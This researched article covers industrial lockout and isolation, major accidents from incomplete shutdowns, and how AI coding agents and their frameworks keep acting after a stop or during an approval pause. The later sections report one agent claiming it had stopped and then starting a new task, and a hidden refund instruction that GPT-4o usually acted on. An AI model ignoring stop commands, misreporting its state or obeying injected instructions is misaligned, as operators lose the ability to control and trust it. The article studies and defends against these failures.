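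One remedy is *double block and bleed*, in which workers close two valves in a row and open a vent between them. Anything that leaks past the first valve escapes through the vent before it can build up against the second. OSHA considers hazardous energy more likely to return when workers rely on a single valve, and it encourages double block and bleed as best practice, although the lockout rule does not require it.

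The vent has to lead somewhere safe. If it connects to a drainage system that other equipment is still using, pressure in that system can push fluid back through the vent. UKOPA therefore advises keeping such a vent closed except during periodic checks. Workers should also test each valve separately, because a second valve that seals can hide a leak in the first. Where possible, they should test with pressure applied in the direction they expect during the job. They should test the isolation again if it stays in place for more than one shift or if they leave it unattended.

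Industrial valves do not always seal perfectly, and current British guidance sets no figure for how much leakage is acceptable, according to HSM's *HSE webinar follow-up* (2026), which prints answers from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Each company has to decide, considering how dangerous the fluid is and what a release would do. This makes sense, since a slow drip of water is far less dangerous than the same volume of toxic gas, but it also means companies can underestimate the risk. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that some oil and gas operators went ahead with complex isolations involving several leaking valves when they should have waited for a shutdown. Their risk assessments also frequently missed trapped fluids and sources of pressure.

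Pressure can return to an isolated pipe even if neither valve leaks. Liquid that completely fills the pipe between two closed valves has no room to expand, so warming it by one degree can raise the pressure by several bar. GCAP CoolCast's *Palmer Interpretation Letter*, which concerns refrigeration plants, quotes an OSHA letter that calls for relief or expansion devices where valves can automatically trap liquid. A capacitor can also regain voltage after a brief discharge, because charge held in its insulating layer slowly returns to the terminals, so technicians often leave a shorting wire in place while they work.

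### Backup supplies

Cutting the power sometimes turns on another source. A hospital or data centre may have batteries that take over immediately when the mains fails, and a generator that starts some seconds later. If a mechanic opens a switch upstream of the point where the backup controls sense the supply, they detect the same loss of supply as in a power cut. The generator may then start and make the equipment live again.

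If a backup generator takes ten seconds to start, a mechanic who measures the voltage after five seconds correctly reads zero and then touches a live conductor. It is safer to lock open a switch between the equipment and all of its supplies or, if there is no such switch, to lock out each supply separately. The mechanic should wait longer than the slowest backup takes to start, then measure the voltage where the work will happen. OSHA requires a voltage test even on parts that workers have disconnected and presume safe, because current can sometimes flow back into a circuit from the equipment it normally feeds.

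Sometimes a backup has to stay available during a repair. A reactor's cooling pumps, for example, may depend on generators that start when the mains fails. Before a mechanic repairs one of those pumps, the operators have to isolate it from every supply, including the generators, while leaving the generators able to power the other pumps.

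## Accidents after incomplete shutdowns, and how far lockout has reduced them

Leaking valves and live backup supplies are most dangerous when people believe the plant is off. After four major accidents, official investigators worked out what the people involved had believed about the plant, what state it was in, and why nobody noticed the difference in time.

### Piper Alpha: two permits for one pump

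Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Two of its pumps pushed condensate, a flammable liquid that forms from natural gas, into a pipeline. On 6 July 1988, workers shut down pump A for maintenance. Under a separate permit, contractors removed a relief valve from the pump's pipework for testing. They could not refit it before their shift ended at 6 p.m., so they left a metal plate over the open pipe and suspended the job overnight.

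Shortly before ten, the other pump stopped and would not restart. The night shift knew that maintenance on pump A had not begun, so they concluded it was ready to use. Lord Cullen's public inquiry reported in 1990 that the shift did not know about the missing valve. The two permits did not refer to each other, the suspended one was in a different office, and nobody had mentioned it at the shift handover. The plate was also out of sight of the pump. When the operators began to restart pump A, condensate escaped around the plate, which was probably loose, and exploded.

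The accident killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. The emergency shutdown stopped production on the platform, but the pipelines linking it to other platforms were still full of high-pressure gas. About twenty minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst one of these pipelines and the fire grew enormously.

Cullen had direct evidence about the permits, but he had to infer the source of the leak, partly from survivors' accounts and experiments, because much of the wreckage was on the seabed. He recommended that offshore operators lock isolation valves shut and tag them during maintenance. If the contractors had put their own lock on pump A, the night shift could not have restarted it, whether or not they knew why the lock was there.

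### Fukushima Daiichi: shut down but not cooled

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic insertion of control rods in the three reactors that were running at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The rods shut the reactors down, but the fuel still produced decay heat and needed cooling. The earthquake had cut the station off from the grid, so diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded almost all the generators, much of the switchgear and some of the batteries.

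Reactor 1 had a cooling system called an isolation condenser, which needs no pumps. Steam from the reactor condenses in pipes that run through a tank of water, then flows back as water. The operators had been opening and closing a valve to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and the valve was closed when the wave arrived. The loss of battery power then caused other valves in the system to start closing. The designers had intended this to keep steam from escaping if a pipe broke, but it was the wrong response in a reactor with no other cooling.

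The indicator lights had gone out, so the operators could not tell which valves were open. Staff looked for steam from the condenser's vent, but none of the operators had ever seen the system running, so they could not judge how much steam to expect. A Japanese government investigation found that the station's emergency headquarters wrongly assumed for hours that the condenser was working. The control room operators knew more, but their doubts did not reach the people in charge.

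At about 9:20 that evening, a gauge showed water above the top of the fuel. The gauge compared the reactor's water with a separate column of water, and heat had probably boiled some of that column away, making the reading too high. According to a later analysis by TEPCO, the station's owner, fuel damage had begun more than two hours earlier. The staff had no reliable way to check the cooling after the power failed.

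All three reactors melted down. Reactor 4 held no fuel, but its building exploded too, because hydrogen from reactor 3 had flowed in through shared exhaust ducts. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Officials have attributed over 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to hardship after the disaster, including the evacuation.

### Torrance: a standby mode treated as safe

ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, had a unit that used a hot powdered catalyst to turn heavy oil into petrol. The oil vapour on one side of the unit had to be kept apart from the air on the other. Exhaust from the air side passed through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with electrically charged plates and produces sparks in normal use.

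On 16 February 2015, a vibrating turbine caused the unit to switch automatically to a standby mode called "Safe Park". This stopped the flow of fresh oil, but hydrocarbons remained in the distillation column and the precipitator stayed on. Two barriers were supposed to separate the oil from the air. One was a plug of catalyst resting on a closed valve, and the other was steam, which kept the pressure in the reactor higher than in the column.

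The first barrier was lost within minutes. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reports in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) that catalyst had eroded about 100 square centimetres of the valve over six years. The refinery had tested the valve by partly closing it while the unit was running, which showed that it moved but not that it could seal.

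Managers reused a 2012 exemption from the refinery's isolation rules so that they could open the turbine without shutting down the whole unit. The exemption required at least 0.9 tonnes of steam an hour. On the morning of 18 February, so much steam was escaping from an open pipe joint that workers could not safely approach it. A supervisor ordered workers to reduce the steam, and the flow through the main inlet fell from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4.

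This was still well above the minimum, but nobody had calculated whether the minimum was enough. The catalyst plug had held in 2012 but not in 2015, when a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the pressure in the column. Oil vapour flowed backwards through the reactor and the worn valve and reached the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48.

Before the explosion, an operator had asked whether the steam figure should be much higher, and a supervisor had replied that engineers had looked at it. A manager wrote in notes that morning, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" "Variance" was the refinery's name for the exemption. Gas alarms worn by workers had begun to sound forty minutes before the explosion.

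Four contractors were injured while running away and needed first aid. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

ExxonMobil kept the unit on standby because restarting from standby was quicker than restarting after a full shutdown, and because managers believed that a full shutdown, which was not routine, might create greater hazards. Shutdowns and restarts do carry risks, but once the valve was leaking, nobody analysed whether it was safe to rely on steam alone. Under the refinery's own lockout procedure, control valves did not count as isolation, so following it would have prevented workers from opening the joint while the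 unit was on standby.

ExxonMobil had also kept the precipitator on to comply with air-pollution rules. The refinery's next owner changed the controls so that the precipitator switches off when the main air blower stops, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. This would cut the power early in a similar accident, but the danger might remain for a while, because the CSB found industry references suggesting that a precipitator can still ignite gas for hours after it is switched off.

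### Deer Park: a locked pipe beside a live one

The PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, had two identical systems for separating hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can kill almost instantly at high concentrations. In October 2024, one system was shut down for maintenance while the other kept running. Operators had emptied the first system, locked its valves and arranged for metal plates called blinds to be inserted in its pipes. On 10 October, after the maintenance, contractors set out to remove the 15 blinds.

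An operator walked through the job with the crew and showed that the pipes at the first 13 blinds were empty by opening drains, reading gauges and testing the air. He left out the last two blinds, on the hydrogen sulphide pipes, because he expected to be there when the crew opened them. He then left to do other work, and at about 3:30 p.m. he handed over to the next shift and went home. The permit required an operator to be present "for each break", meaning each time the crew opened a pipe, but the contractors' foreman thought this applied only to the first break that morning.

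Less than an hour later, two workers went to remove one of the last blinds and found two identical, unlabelled pipes about 1.5 metres apart. They did not see the tag for the blind, which hung on a railing above them, but they did see a red locking device on one of the pipes. On their previous job such devices had marked where blinds were installed, so they unbolted that pipe, which belonged to the running system.

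About 12 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide escaped. It killed one of the two workers and another contractor about 75 metres downwind. A control room operator closed a valve upstream of the leak after 26 minutes, but gas then flowed back from downstream, and the release lasted nearly an hour. Thirteen more workers went to medical facilities for checks.

At the PEMEX Deer Park refinery, the isolation had been done properly, but the workers opened a pipe that was not part of it. They had spent the previous days in a neighbouring unit where everything was empty, and nobody had made it clear to them that they had moved to one that was partly running. The missing steps were to identify the pipe and to test it immediately before opening it. The CSB's *Fatal Hydrogen Sulfide Release at PEMEX Deer Park Refinery* (2026) concludes that a separate permit for the last two blinds would probably have brought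 an operator to the spot.

Similar mistakes happened twice more within eight months. In February 2025, contractors at a refinery in Martinez, California, opened the wrong joint and started a fire that took three days to put out. In May, operators at a chemical plant in Freeport, Texas, isolated and tagged one of two identical safety devices, but the work permit named the other. Workers opened that one, which was full of liquid chlorine. The CSB found no industry standard for marking the equipment to be opened, and has asked the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to write guidelines.

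### What went wrong repeatedly

People often mistook a partial shutdown for a complete one. At Torrance, standby mode stopped production but left oil vapour and a source of sparks in place. At Deer Park, the workers thought the whole area was out of service when only half of their unit was. Even at Fukushima, where everyone knew the reactors needed cooling, the emergency headquarters wrongly thought reactor 1 was being cooled.

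They also relied on indirect signs. At Torrance, they judged the level of catalyst above the valve by the valve's position, and the difference in pressure by the flow of steam. Both signs had been adequate in 2012, but by 2015 the valve had worn away and the column's pressure had risen. The CSB recommends measuring the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly. The red device at Deer Park was an even weaker sign, since it was only meant to hold an installed blind in place. A direct test can show people that their expectations are wrong. Safely checking the pressure in the Deer Park pipe would have shown that the pipe was live.

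In all four accidents, somebody had information that the decision-makers lacked or did not use. The gap was between shifts at Piper Alpha, between the control room and the emergency headquarters at Fukushima, and between operators and contractors at Deer Park. At Torrance, the exemption lasted for three years, but the reasoning behind it was lost. Engineers had agreed in 2012 that the job needed both steam and a catalyst plug, but their document required only a closed valve and did not mention the catalyst.

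Better records would help, but only if people see them at the right moment. Piper Alpha had a permit for the missing valve, and Deer Park had a list, a drawing and a tag, but the accidents still happened. A personal lock works even if nobody reads it, but it could not have cooled a reactor or protected workers who opened a pipe that nobody had locked out.

### How people die during maintenance

Most deaths that lockout might prevent involve one machine and one victim. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated 1,281 fatal workplace incidents between 1982 and 1997, and in 152 of them someone was installing, repairing or servicing equipment. NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release of Electrical, Mechanical, and Other Types of Hazardous Energy* (1999) divides these 152 by what went wrong. In 124 (82%), workers had not fully cut off,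 blocked or released the energy. In 17 (11%), they had cut it off but not locked and tagged the controls. In 11 (7%), they had not verified that the energy was gone.

The last figure understates the importance of testing. The three groups add up to 152, so NIOSH seems to have counted each incident only once. A worker who cut off one of two power supplies and did no test would then count only as having failed to cut off the energy, though a test might have saved them. But testing would not have helped some workers, such as the man who climbed onto a moving conveyor to clear a jam and fell into a machine that was compressing cardboard.

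The programme covered only 20 states, so its sample can't show how many such deaths occur nationally. The United Automobile Workers, the union that had petitioned for a lockout rule, attributed 83 of the 414 workplace deaths among its members between 1973 and 1995, or 20%, to inadequate control of hazardous energy.

NIOSH's *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death*, published in 2011, extends the count to 2006. Of the 185 deaths it covers, 142 involved a failure to cut off the energy and 31 a failure to lock and tag. If the two reviews classified cases the same way, failures to lock and tag made up 14 of the 33 added cases, compared with 17 of the first 152. Perhaps more workers were switching machines off without locking and tagging them, but 33 cases are too few to be sure.

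An electrician died at a plant where staff had opened a circuit breaker and hung a tag on it, as their procedure required, but had not locked it. Other staff later restored the power without telling the contractors who were cleaning the equipment, and the electrician touched terminals at 6,900 volts.

Testing whether a machine is off can also kill someone if workers do the steps in the wrong order. At a concrete pipe factory, an operator switched off a mixer at the main breaker and went to make a telephone call. A cleaner who didn't know the mixer was already off apparently turned the breaker back on while trying to turn it off, then climbed inside. The operator came back and pressed the start switch to check that the mixer was dead, and it started with the cleaner inside. Locking the breaker, or making sure the mixer was empty before the test, would have prevented this.

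### How many lives the rule was meant to save

OSHA believed in 1989 that poor control of energy caused nearly 10% of serious accidents in many industries. It predicted that its new lockout rule would prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries serious enough to make people miss work and 31,900 less serious ones. OSHA made these estimates before the rule took effect, so they are not evidence that it worked.

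Many employers still break the lockout rule. OSHA's preliminary figures show 2,443 violations in fiscal year 2024 and 2,177 in 2025, when it was OSHA's fourth most cited standard. Parker, Yamin and colleagues (2016), in *Findings From the National Machine Guarding Program*, note that the rule consistently ranks among the most cited in manufacturing. These counts depend on how many and which workplaces OSHA inspects, so a fall from one year to the next does not show that compliance has improved.

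OSHA reviewed its lockout rule about ten years after adopting it and concluded that it should stay unchanged. According to *Groups* (2000), a report on the review in the trade magazine EHS Today, deaths from machines starting unexpectedly had fallen by 20% to 55% in the car and steel industries. Work was also becoming safer for other reasons, as factories installed newer machines and fewer people did some of the most dangerous jobs. The car industry may also have been unusual, because its main union had been pressing for lockout since the 1970s.

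### Testing whether the rule lowered deaths

The most careful test of the rule found no clear benefit. *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and Webster, 2007) used an *interrupted time series*, comparing the trend in the rate of machinery-related deaths in US manufacturing before and after the rule took effect at the start of 1990. The data covered 1980 to 2001. The study adjusted for changes in the economy and the workforce, and also made comparisons with groups of workers whom the rule should not have affected.

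The unadjusted death rate barely changed during the 1980s, then fell by about 4.6% a year from 1990, or about 40% over eleven years. That is within the range OSHA reported for cars and steel. After the adjustments, however, the rule's estimated effect was an increase of 0.05 deaths a year per 100,000 full-time production workers. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 0.14 to an increase of 0.25, so the result is compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect. The comparisons with other workers did not show a benefit either.

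US manufacturing had about 12 million production workers at the time, so a decrease of 0.14 per 100,000 would mean about 17 fewer deaths a year. OSHA's prediction implied about 90 fewer in manufacturing, where about three quarters of lockout-related accidents happen. On these rough figures, the rule could have saved some lives each year, but probably not nearly as many as OSHA expected.

The study counted all deaths involving machinery, because national records did not identify those that lockout could have prevented. Many machinery deaths happen during normal production, and including them makes a real effect harder to see. Adjusting for economic change could also hide part of the rule's benefit if, for instance, the rule encouraged companies to modernise their factories. The study measured only deaths, so it does not show whether the rule prevented amputations and other injuries.

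Bulzacchelli and colleagues suggest that the rule might have had little effect because some employers already used lockout before 1990 and others ignored the rule afterwards. The study tested the legal requirement rather than lockout itself. A rule can fail to reduce deaths even if the procedure it requires is very effective, because it may not lead many more people to follow that procedure.

### When workers skip lockout

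A second study supports the idea that the main problem is failure to use lockout. In *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing* (2008), Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues read OSHA's summaries of 592 accidents that killed 624 people between 1984 and 1997. They classified each accident using the information about lockout in its summary, without knowing when the accident happened.

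| What the summary showed | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers definitely did not attempt lockout | 348 | 58.8% |
| Workers probably did not attempt it | 55 | 9.3% |
| They attempted it but made a mistake | 31 | 5.2% |
| They controlled the energy but something mechanical failed | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% |

Excluding unclear cases, workers had definitely or probably not attempted lockout in 403 of 441 accidents (91%). This does not prove that lockout works 91% of the time, because estimating its effectiveness would require knowing how often people service machines with and without it. If workers rarely used lockout, most accidents would happen without it even if it were useless. Physical reasoning still strongly favours lockout, since a machine with no energy in it cannot crush anyone.

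Workers definitely did not attempt lockout in 59.6% of accidents before the rule took effect and 57.2% afterwards. This small drop adds only weak evidence against the rule, because the share can stay high even if the rule saves many lives. If the rule had led half of the workers who used to skip lockout to start using it, deaths would have fallen sharply, but most of the remaining victims would still have been people who skipped it.

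The study is more informative about when people skip lockout. Victims were often doing ordinary work. Repairs accounted for 18% of the accidents, cleaning for 17% and clearing jams for 11%. Almost as many machine operators and production workers died as maintenance workers, though the summaries left out the occupation of 44% of the victims. An operator clearing the same conveyor for the third time in a shift may not think of the task as maintenance. Some other tasks, such as finding a fault, may require the machine to have power for part of the job, and the worker has to notice when that part is over.

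Accident summaries rarely show what the victim was thinking, so interviews with survivors are valuable. At Deer Park, the workers did not check for locked valves because they believed everything around them was already empty. One of them could tell from photographs whether a blind was open or closed, but he had not looked that day. The CSB also interviewed operators who had worried about moving crews from an empty unit to a live one, where different rules applied.

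In other cases, lockout is hard to do. NIOSH describes a mechanic repairing a machine that strips bark from logs. To make it safe, he needed to disconnect six electrical supplies and one supply of compressed air, then release the air still in the lines. He locked out only two of the electrical supplies. The machine's automatic controls stayed on, and its rollers closed on his head. His employer had trained him in lockout generally, but its procedures did not say where the seven disconnection points were. NIOSH recommends that manufacturers build machines with fewer disconnection points and put them in easier places, so that workers are less likely to miss one.

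Small companies may also have no one whose job is to organise lockout. Parker and colleagues tested a programme in which insurers' safety consultants visited small metalworking businesses, evaluated their machines and lockout procedures, and helped them improve. Among the 160 businesses that completed it, adding a safety committee of managers and workers was associated with a rise of 33 percentage points in the lockout score. The businesses that set up committees may have been keener to improve in the first place, and a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Still, the result suggests that employers can do a lot to make lockout more common, and that leaving it to each worker's judgement works less well.

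## Processes and tool calls that continue after an agent is stopped

In most fatal lockout accidents, workers had not tried to isolate the machine. Users of coding agents, by contrast, may press the stop button and see the agent appear to stop while a program it launched keeps running. This happens partly because of how operating systems end programs and partly because of how agent runtimes handle tool calls.

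### How an operating system ends a program

To end a process on Linux, another program sends it a *signal*, a brief notification delivered by the kernel (the core of the operating system). The program usually tries SIGTERM first. The process can respond by exiting at once, running clean-up code before it exits, or ignoring the signal. SIGKILL also ends a process, but the Linux manual page *signal(7)* lists it as one of two signals that no process can catch, block or ignore.

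A request to exit normally comes first because forcing a process to end can leave its open files in a bad state. But even SIGKILL, the signal that forces a process to end, can fail to work promptly, according to *Process Termination*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of computer defences. If a process is waiting for a disk that has gone offline, the kernel may hold the signal back until the wait ends. A process stuck like this can prevent the computer from shutting down until someone cuts the power.

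A process that has ended can also stay in the system's process list until its parent, the process that started it, collects its exit status. Programmers call this a *zombie*. It runs no code but takes up a place in the list, which has limited space. In *Bug Report*, a user of the ChatGPT app for Mac describes zombies from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accumulating until the terminal and other tools could not start new programs. Killing the app solved the problem because the operating system then took over as the zombies' parent and cleared them.

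### Why killing a parent need not kill its children

An orphan process, unlike a zombie, is still running. Suppose an agent's runtime starts a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, and the shell starts a build. If the runtime sends SIGKILL to the shell, the shell ends before it can pass a signal on to the build, which keeps running as an orphan. A forced stop can therefore leave more processes running than a signal that gives the shell time to stop the build first.

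When a process's parent exits, Linux gives the orphaned process a new parent. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the new parent is the nearest living ancestor registered as a "subreaper", a process that takes over orphans below it. If there is no subreaper, the new parent is normally the system's first process. On many Linux computers, that is systemd, which starts and supervises the system's services. The new parent is notified when the orphan exits, but does not automatically stop it. This is useful for programs such as web servers, which often need to keep running after the window that launched them closes.

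A signal can also go to a whole *process group*. A child process normally starts in its parent's group, and pressing Ctrl+C in a terminal sends an interrupt to every process in the foreground group. But The R Blog's *(Not) interrupting background tasks with Ctrl+C* (2023) describes how a shell can start a background task that stays in the group and ignores the interrupt. A process can also move to a new group, and signals sent to the old group then do not reach it.

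Linux has a more thorough method called *control groups*. A child process starts in its parent's control group and stays there even if it changes process group or its parent exits. The Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* explains that writing "1" to a file called cgroup.kill sends SIGKILL to every process in the control group and the groups below it, including any that are starting at that moment. A "populated" flag changes to 0 when no live process remains, so an operator can check the result without relying on the agent. A process with enough permissions can move itself to another control group before the kill, so the agent must not have those permissions.

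Containers offer similar protection. A container gives a program an isolated view of the computer, usually with its own process numbering. Kerrisk notes in a revision to the Linux manual that the container's first process adopts orphaned processes inside it unless another process has registered to do so. If the first process ends, the kernel kills every other process in the container.

| Method | What it ends | What may continue |
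|---|---|---|
| SIGTERM to one process | That process, if it complies | Its children, or the process itself |
| SIGKILL to one process | That process, unless it is stuck in the kernel | Its children |
| SIGKILL to a process group | Every process in the group | Children that have moved to another group |
| cgroup.kill | Every process in the control group and those below it | Programs that an outside service started for the agent |
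| SIGKILL to a container's first process | Every process in the container | Programs that an outside service started for the agent |

The last two rows matter because an agent can have another service start a program. If it uses systemd to run a build, the build is a child process of systemd and is outside the agent's control group.

### One command that outlived the stop button

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a report on the company's forum, a user tested version 1.6.45, built on 22 September 2025. The user asked the agent to run "sleep 300", which waits 300 seconds and then exits. A list of the Linux computer's processes showed the command under Cursor. After the user pressed stop, a second list showed the command still running, but its parent was now systemd.

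The new parent suggests that a process between Cursor and the command had ended while the command kept running, so Linux handed the command to systemd. If the user had pressed stop after 20 seconds, "sleep" would have continued for another 280 seconds. That is harmless, but a build that kept running could interfere with the next build in the same folder. The user suggested putting each command in its own control group, which would have let Cursor end it reliably.

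Cursor's staff replied they would look into the report. The user found the same fault in version 1.7.17, built a week later, and complained about having to kill leftover programs by hand after every cancelled command. The thread later closed automatically, with no fix announced.

The display can make such a fault harder to notice. In *1.7.11*, another report from autumn 2025, Artemonim describes stopping Cursor's agent while it was running a script on a physical device. The interface showed "Cancelled", but the script kept running until it finished. The user could tell it was still running only from the computer's processor use and the device's screen. Cursor's staff could not reproduce the fault at first, and the user eventually went back to an older version.

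An agent's own statement that it has stopped is no more reliable. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, Cursor's agent wrote that it had stopped and was waiting for instructions, then immediately began a new task. Cursor's staff called this a critical bug, and a user reported it again in a version built on 1 January 2026.

A program can also list a task as running after it has finished. A user of Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, reported this in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*. Tests had finished but were still listed as running, the stop button had no visible effect, and leftover processes named "log" used most of the computer's processing power. This happened with three different models, which suggests that the fault was in Antigravity rather than in the models.

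Leftover processes can build up even when no one stops the agent. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex user with 791 leftover processes occupying about 13.5 gigabytes of memory. Codex had started helper programs to connect its subagents to tools but did not shut them down when the subagents finished.

These reports show several ways that stop buttons can fail, but not how often they do. People rarely file a report when a button works, and they don't file one if they never notice that a program kept running.

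### What the stop controls are designed to stop

Claude Code has several controls that stop different kinds of work, so a user who wants to stop everything has to know which kinds are running. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Esc stops the current response or tool call. To kill the session's background subagents, the user must press a separate shortcut twice within three seconds. When Claude Code exits, any commands it has moved to the background also end, but whole background sessions keep running under their supervisor process.

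Docker's agent software has a tool that stops a background job and its child processes, according to Docker's *Background Jobs Tool*. A separate tool waits for a job to finish, by default for up to 60 seconds. If the time runs out first, the tool stops waiting but the job continues. An operator could easily mistake this limit for a limit on how long the job can run.

A stop that covers more than one command can be inconvenient. In *After updating Cursor, it is no longer possible to terminate the processes*, a user of a June 2026 version wanted to end one stuck command and let the agent continue. Cursor's staff confirmed that the stop button now cancelled the agent's whole turn, and gave no date for a change. Users need to be able to stop either one command or everything, and to know which they are doing.

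### Testing six agent frameworks

Khan's *Stop Means Stop* found that none of six agent frameworks fully met operators' expectations for pausing and cancelling. It sets out those expectations as a "barrier contract" with four clauses, which cover approval, rejection, resumption and stopping. The stopping clause applies to timeouts as well as cancellations.

No framework formally specifies all this. Khan infers the contract from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and practitioners' advice, so a violation may be a deliberate design choice. It still matters to an operator who clicks "reject" and assumes that nothing happened.

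Khan wrote small test workflows from ordinary functions, without a language model. Each function added a line to a log at the point where a real tool would send an email or take a payment, so the log showed whether an action had happened at the wrong time or more than once. Khan defined what would count as a violation before each test. Because the tests used no model, any violation came from the framework.

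Khan uses the term *sibling leak* for an action that a parallel branch takes during an approval pause. Suppose an agent asks for approval to issue a refund and, in the same step, sends an email confirming it. The operator can reject the refund, but the customer already has the email. Reacting faster would not help, because the framework finishes the parallel action before it returns control to the operator.

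In a *replay*, an action happens twice. For example, if a step charges a card and then pauses for approval of something else, some frameworks restart the step from the beginning after the approval and charge the card again. In a *cancellation orphan*, a tool finishes its action after the run has been reported as cancelled. In a *timeout zombie*, a tool finishes its action after the call has been reported as timed out. The tool is still running at that point, whereas an operating system's zombie process has already exited.

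| Framework | Sibling leak | Replay | Cancellation orphan | Timeout zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, in threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, in threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, in threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, in threads | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |
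| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside. The differences between the frameworks show that some of the failures are avoidable. The three without replay save completed work and reuse it when the run resumes.

Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to check whether the sibling leak occurred outside the hand-written tests. All 577 actions that shared a step with an approval pause ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions that depended on the approval did. The leak is therefore predictable, and developers can avoid it by putting sensitive actions after the approval instead of in the same step.

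### Why threads and promises are hard to interrupt

A process can run several sequences of instructions at the same time, called *threads*, which share the same memory. SIGKILL ends a whole process with all its threads. Forcing a single thread to end is riskier, because it might be halfway through changing data that other threads need, and Python has no supported way to do it. When an operator cancels a run, the framework can stop waiting for a thread and report the run as cancelled, but the thread keeps running, so an email it was about to send still goes out.

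Python can cancel *asynchronous* functions more cleanly. These functions give up control at marked points, such as while waiting for a reply from a website, and Python can end them there by raising an error. Cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested such functions. The same tool could therefore stop correctly if written as an asynchronous function but keep running if written as an ordinary one, and the stop button would look the same in both cases.

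In JavaScript, an object called a *promise* represents the future result of an operation, and it has no cancel command. Programmers can pass an "abort signal" to the code doing the work, but the work stops only if that code checks the signal and acts on it. LangGraph.js, a framework for building AI agents, acknowledged a cancellation, but the cancelled action still happened.

OpenAI's framework avoids part of the problem by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot interrupt. Another option is to run each risky tool in its own process, inside a control group that the runtime can kill. This takes some time and memory, but it allows the stop button to end the tool.

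### How often models trigger the leak

Khan tested whether real models would trigger the sibling leak by connecting four models to LangGraph and having each attempt three tasks, 100 times per task. An action took effect during an approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

Khan chose these tasks because they produced the leak, which also depended on how the workflow was arranged. When a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup, the test put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. LangGraph carried out the action every time despite the pause. If a developer had attached the approval to the consequential action, only the lookup should have gone ahead. The 215 leaks show that real models can trigger the fault, but not how often it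 harms anyone in practice.

Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude working on τ-bench, a benchmark of ordinary customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The models often looked up several things at once but usually made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches of requests that included a change also included a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 of these batches that it sent, and Claude never did.

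This habit is weak protection because it depends on the task and the model. GPT-4o requested both changes together in all 500 runs when Khan gave it five jobs that each needed two changes, such as deploying software and notifying the team. An attacker can also induce this. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's message, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently, but the frameworks would still need a barrier that works whatever the model does.

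Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures on the issue trackers of three projects. Six concerned replay, five concerned parallel approvals, and two concerned cancelled work that continued. None of the five reports on parallel approvals described an action taking place while someone was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's tests. Operators might not notice such an action or might blame the tool, which could explain the lack of reports but doesn't show that the failure is common.

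### A gate outside the runtime

Khan argues that a framework has three options when an approval and another action share a step. It can make the other action wait for the decision and lose some speed, let it run and accept the leak, or run each action only if a component that tracks the pause allows it. Khan built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate program so that it could work with any framework.

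Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the run's identity and a key that identifies the action. SoundGate blocks the action if an operator has cancelled the run, if SoundGate has already released the same action, or if someone has rejected the action. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise, SoundGate releases the action and the tool proceeds. A thread that survives cancellation can continue computing, but SoundGate blocks it from sending its email.

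With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. It also blocked the violations that Khan had found in all six frameworks. A request took about 53 microseconds in a simple test and about 1.1 milliseconds per change in τ-bench conversations, which lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Saving each decision to disk so that it survives a crash typically raised the delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. This is a short delay for an action that may already be waiting minutes for a person's approval. In 20 conversations, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, but that is too few to rule out occasional problems.

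SoundGate works only if every action passes through it, a condition that Khan calls *complete mediation*. Connecting a tool takes about 22 lines of Python, but a developer has to find every tool that can change something, because any forgotten tool can act without permission. Linux can block a tool's network access except to SoundGate, so that a forgotten tool fails visibly. Khan tested this with all five Python frameworks. Changes to shared files, or messages to other programs on the same computer, need additional restrictions.

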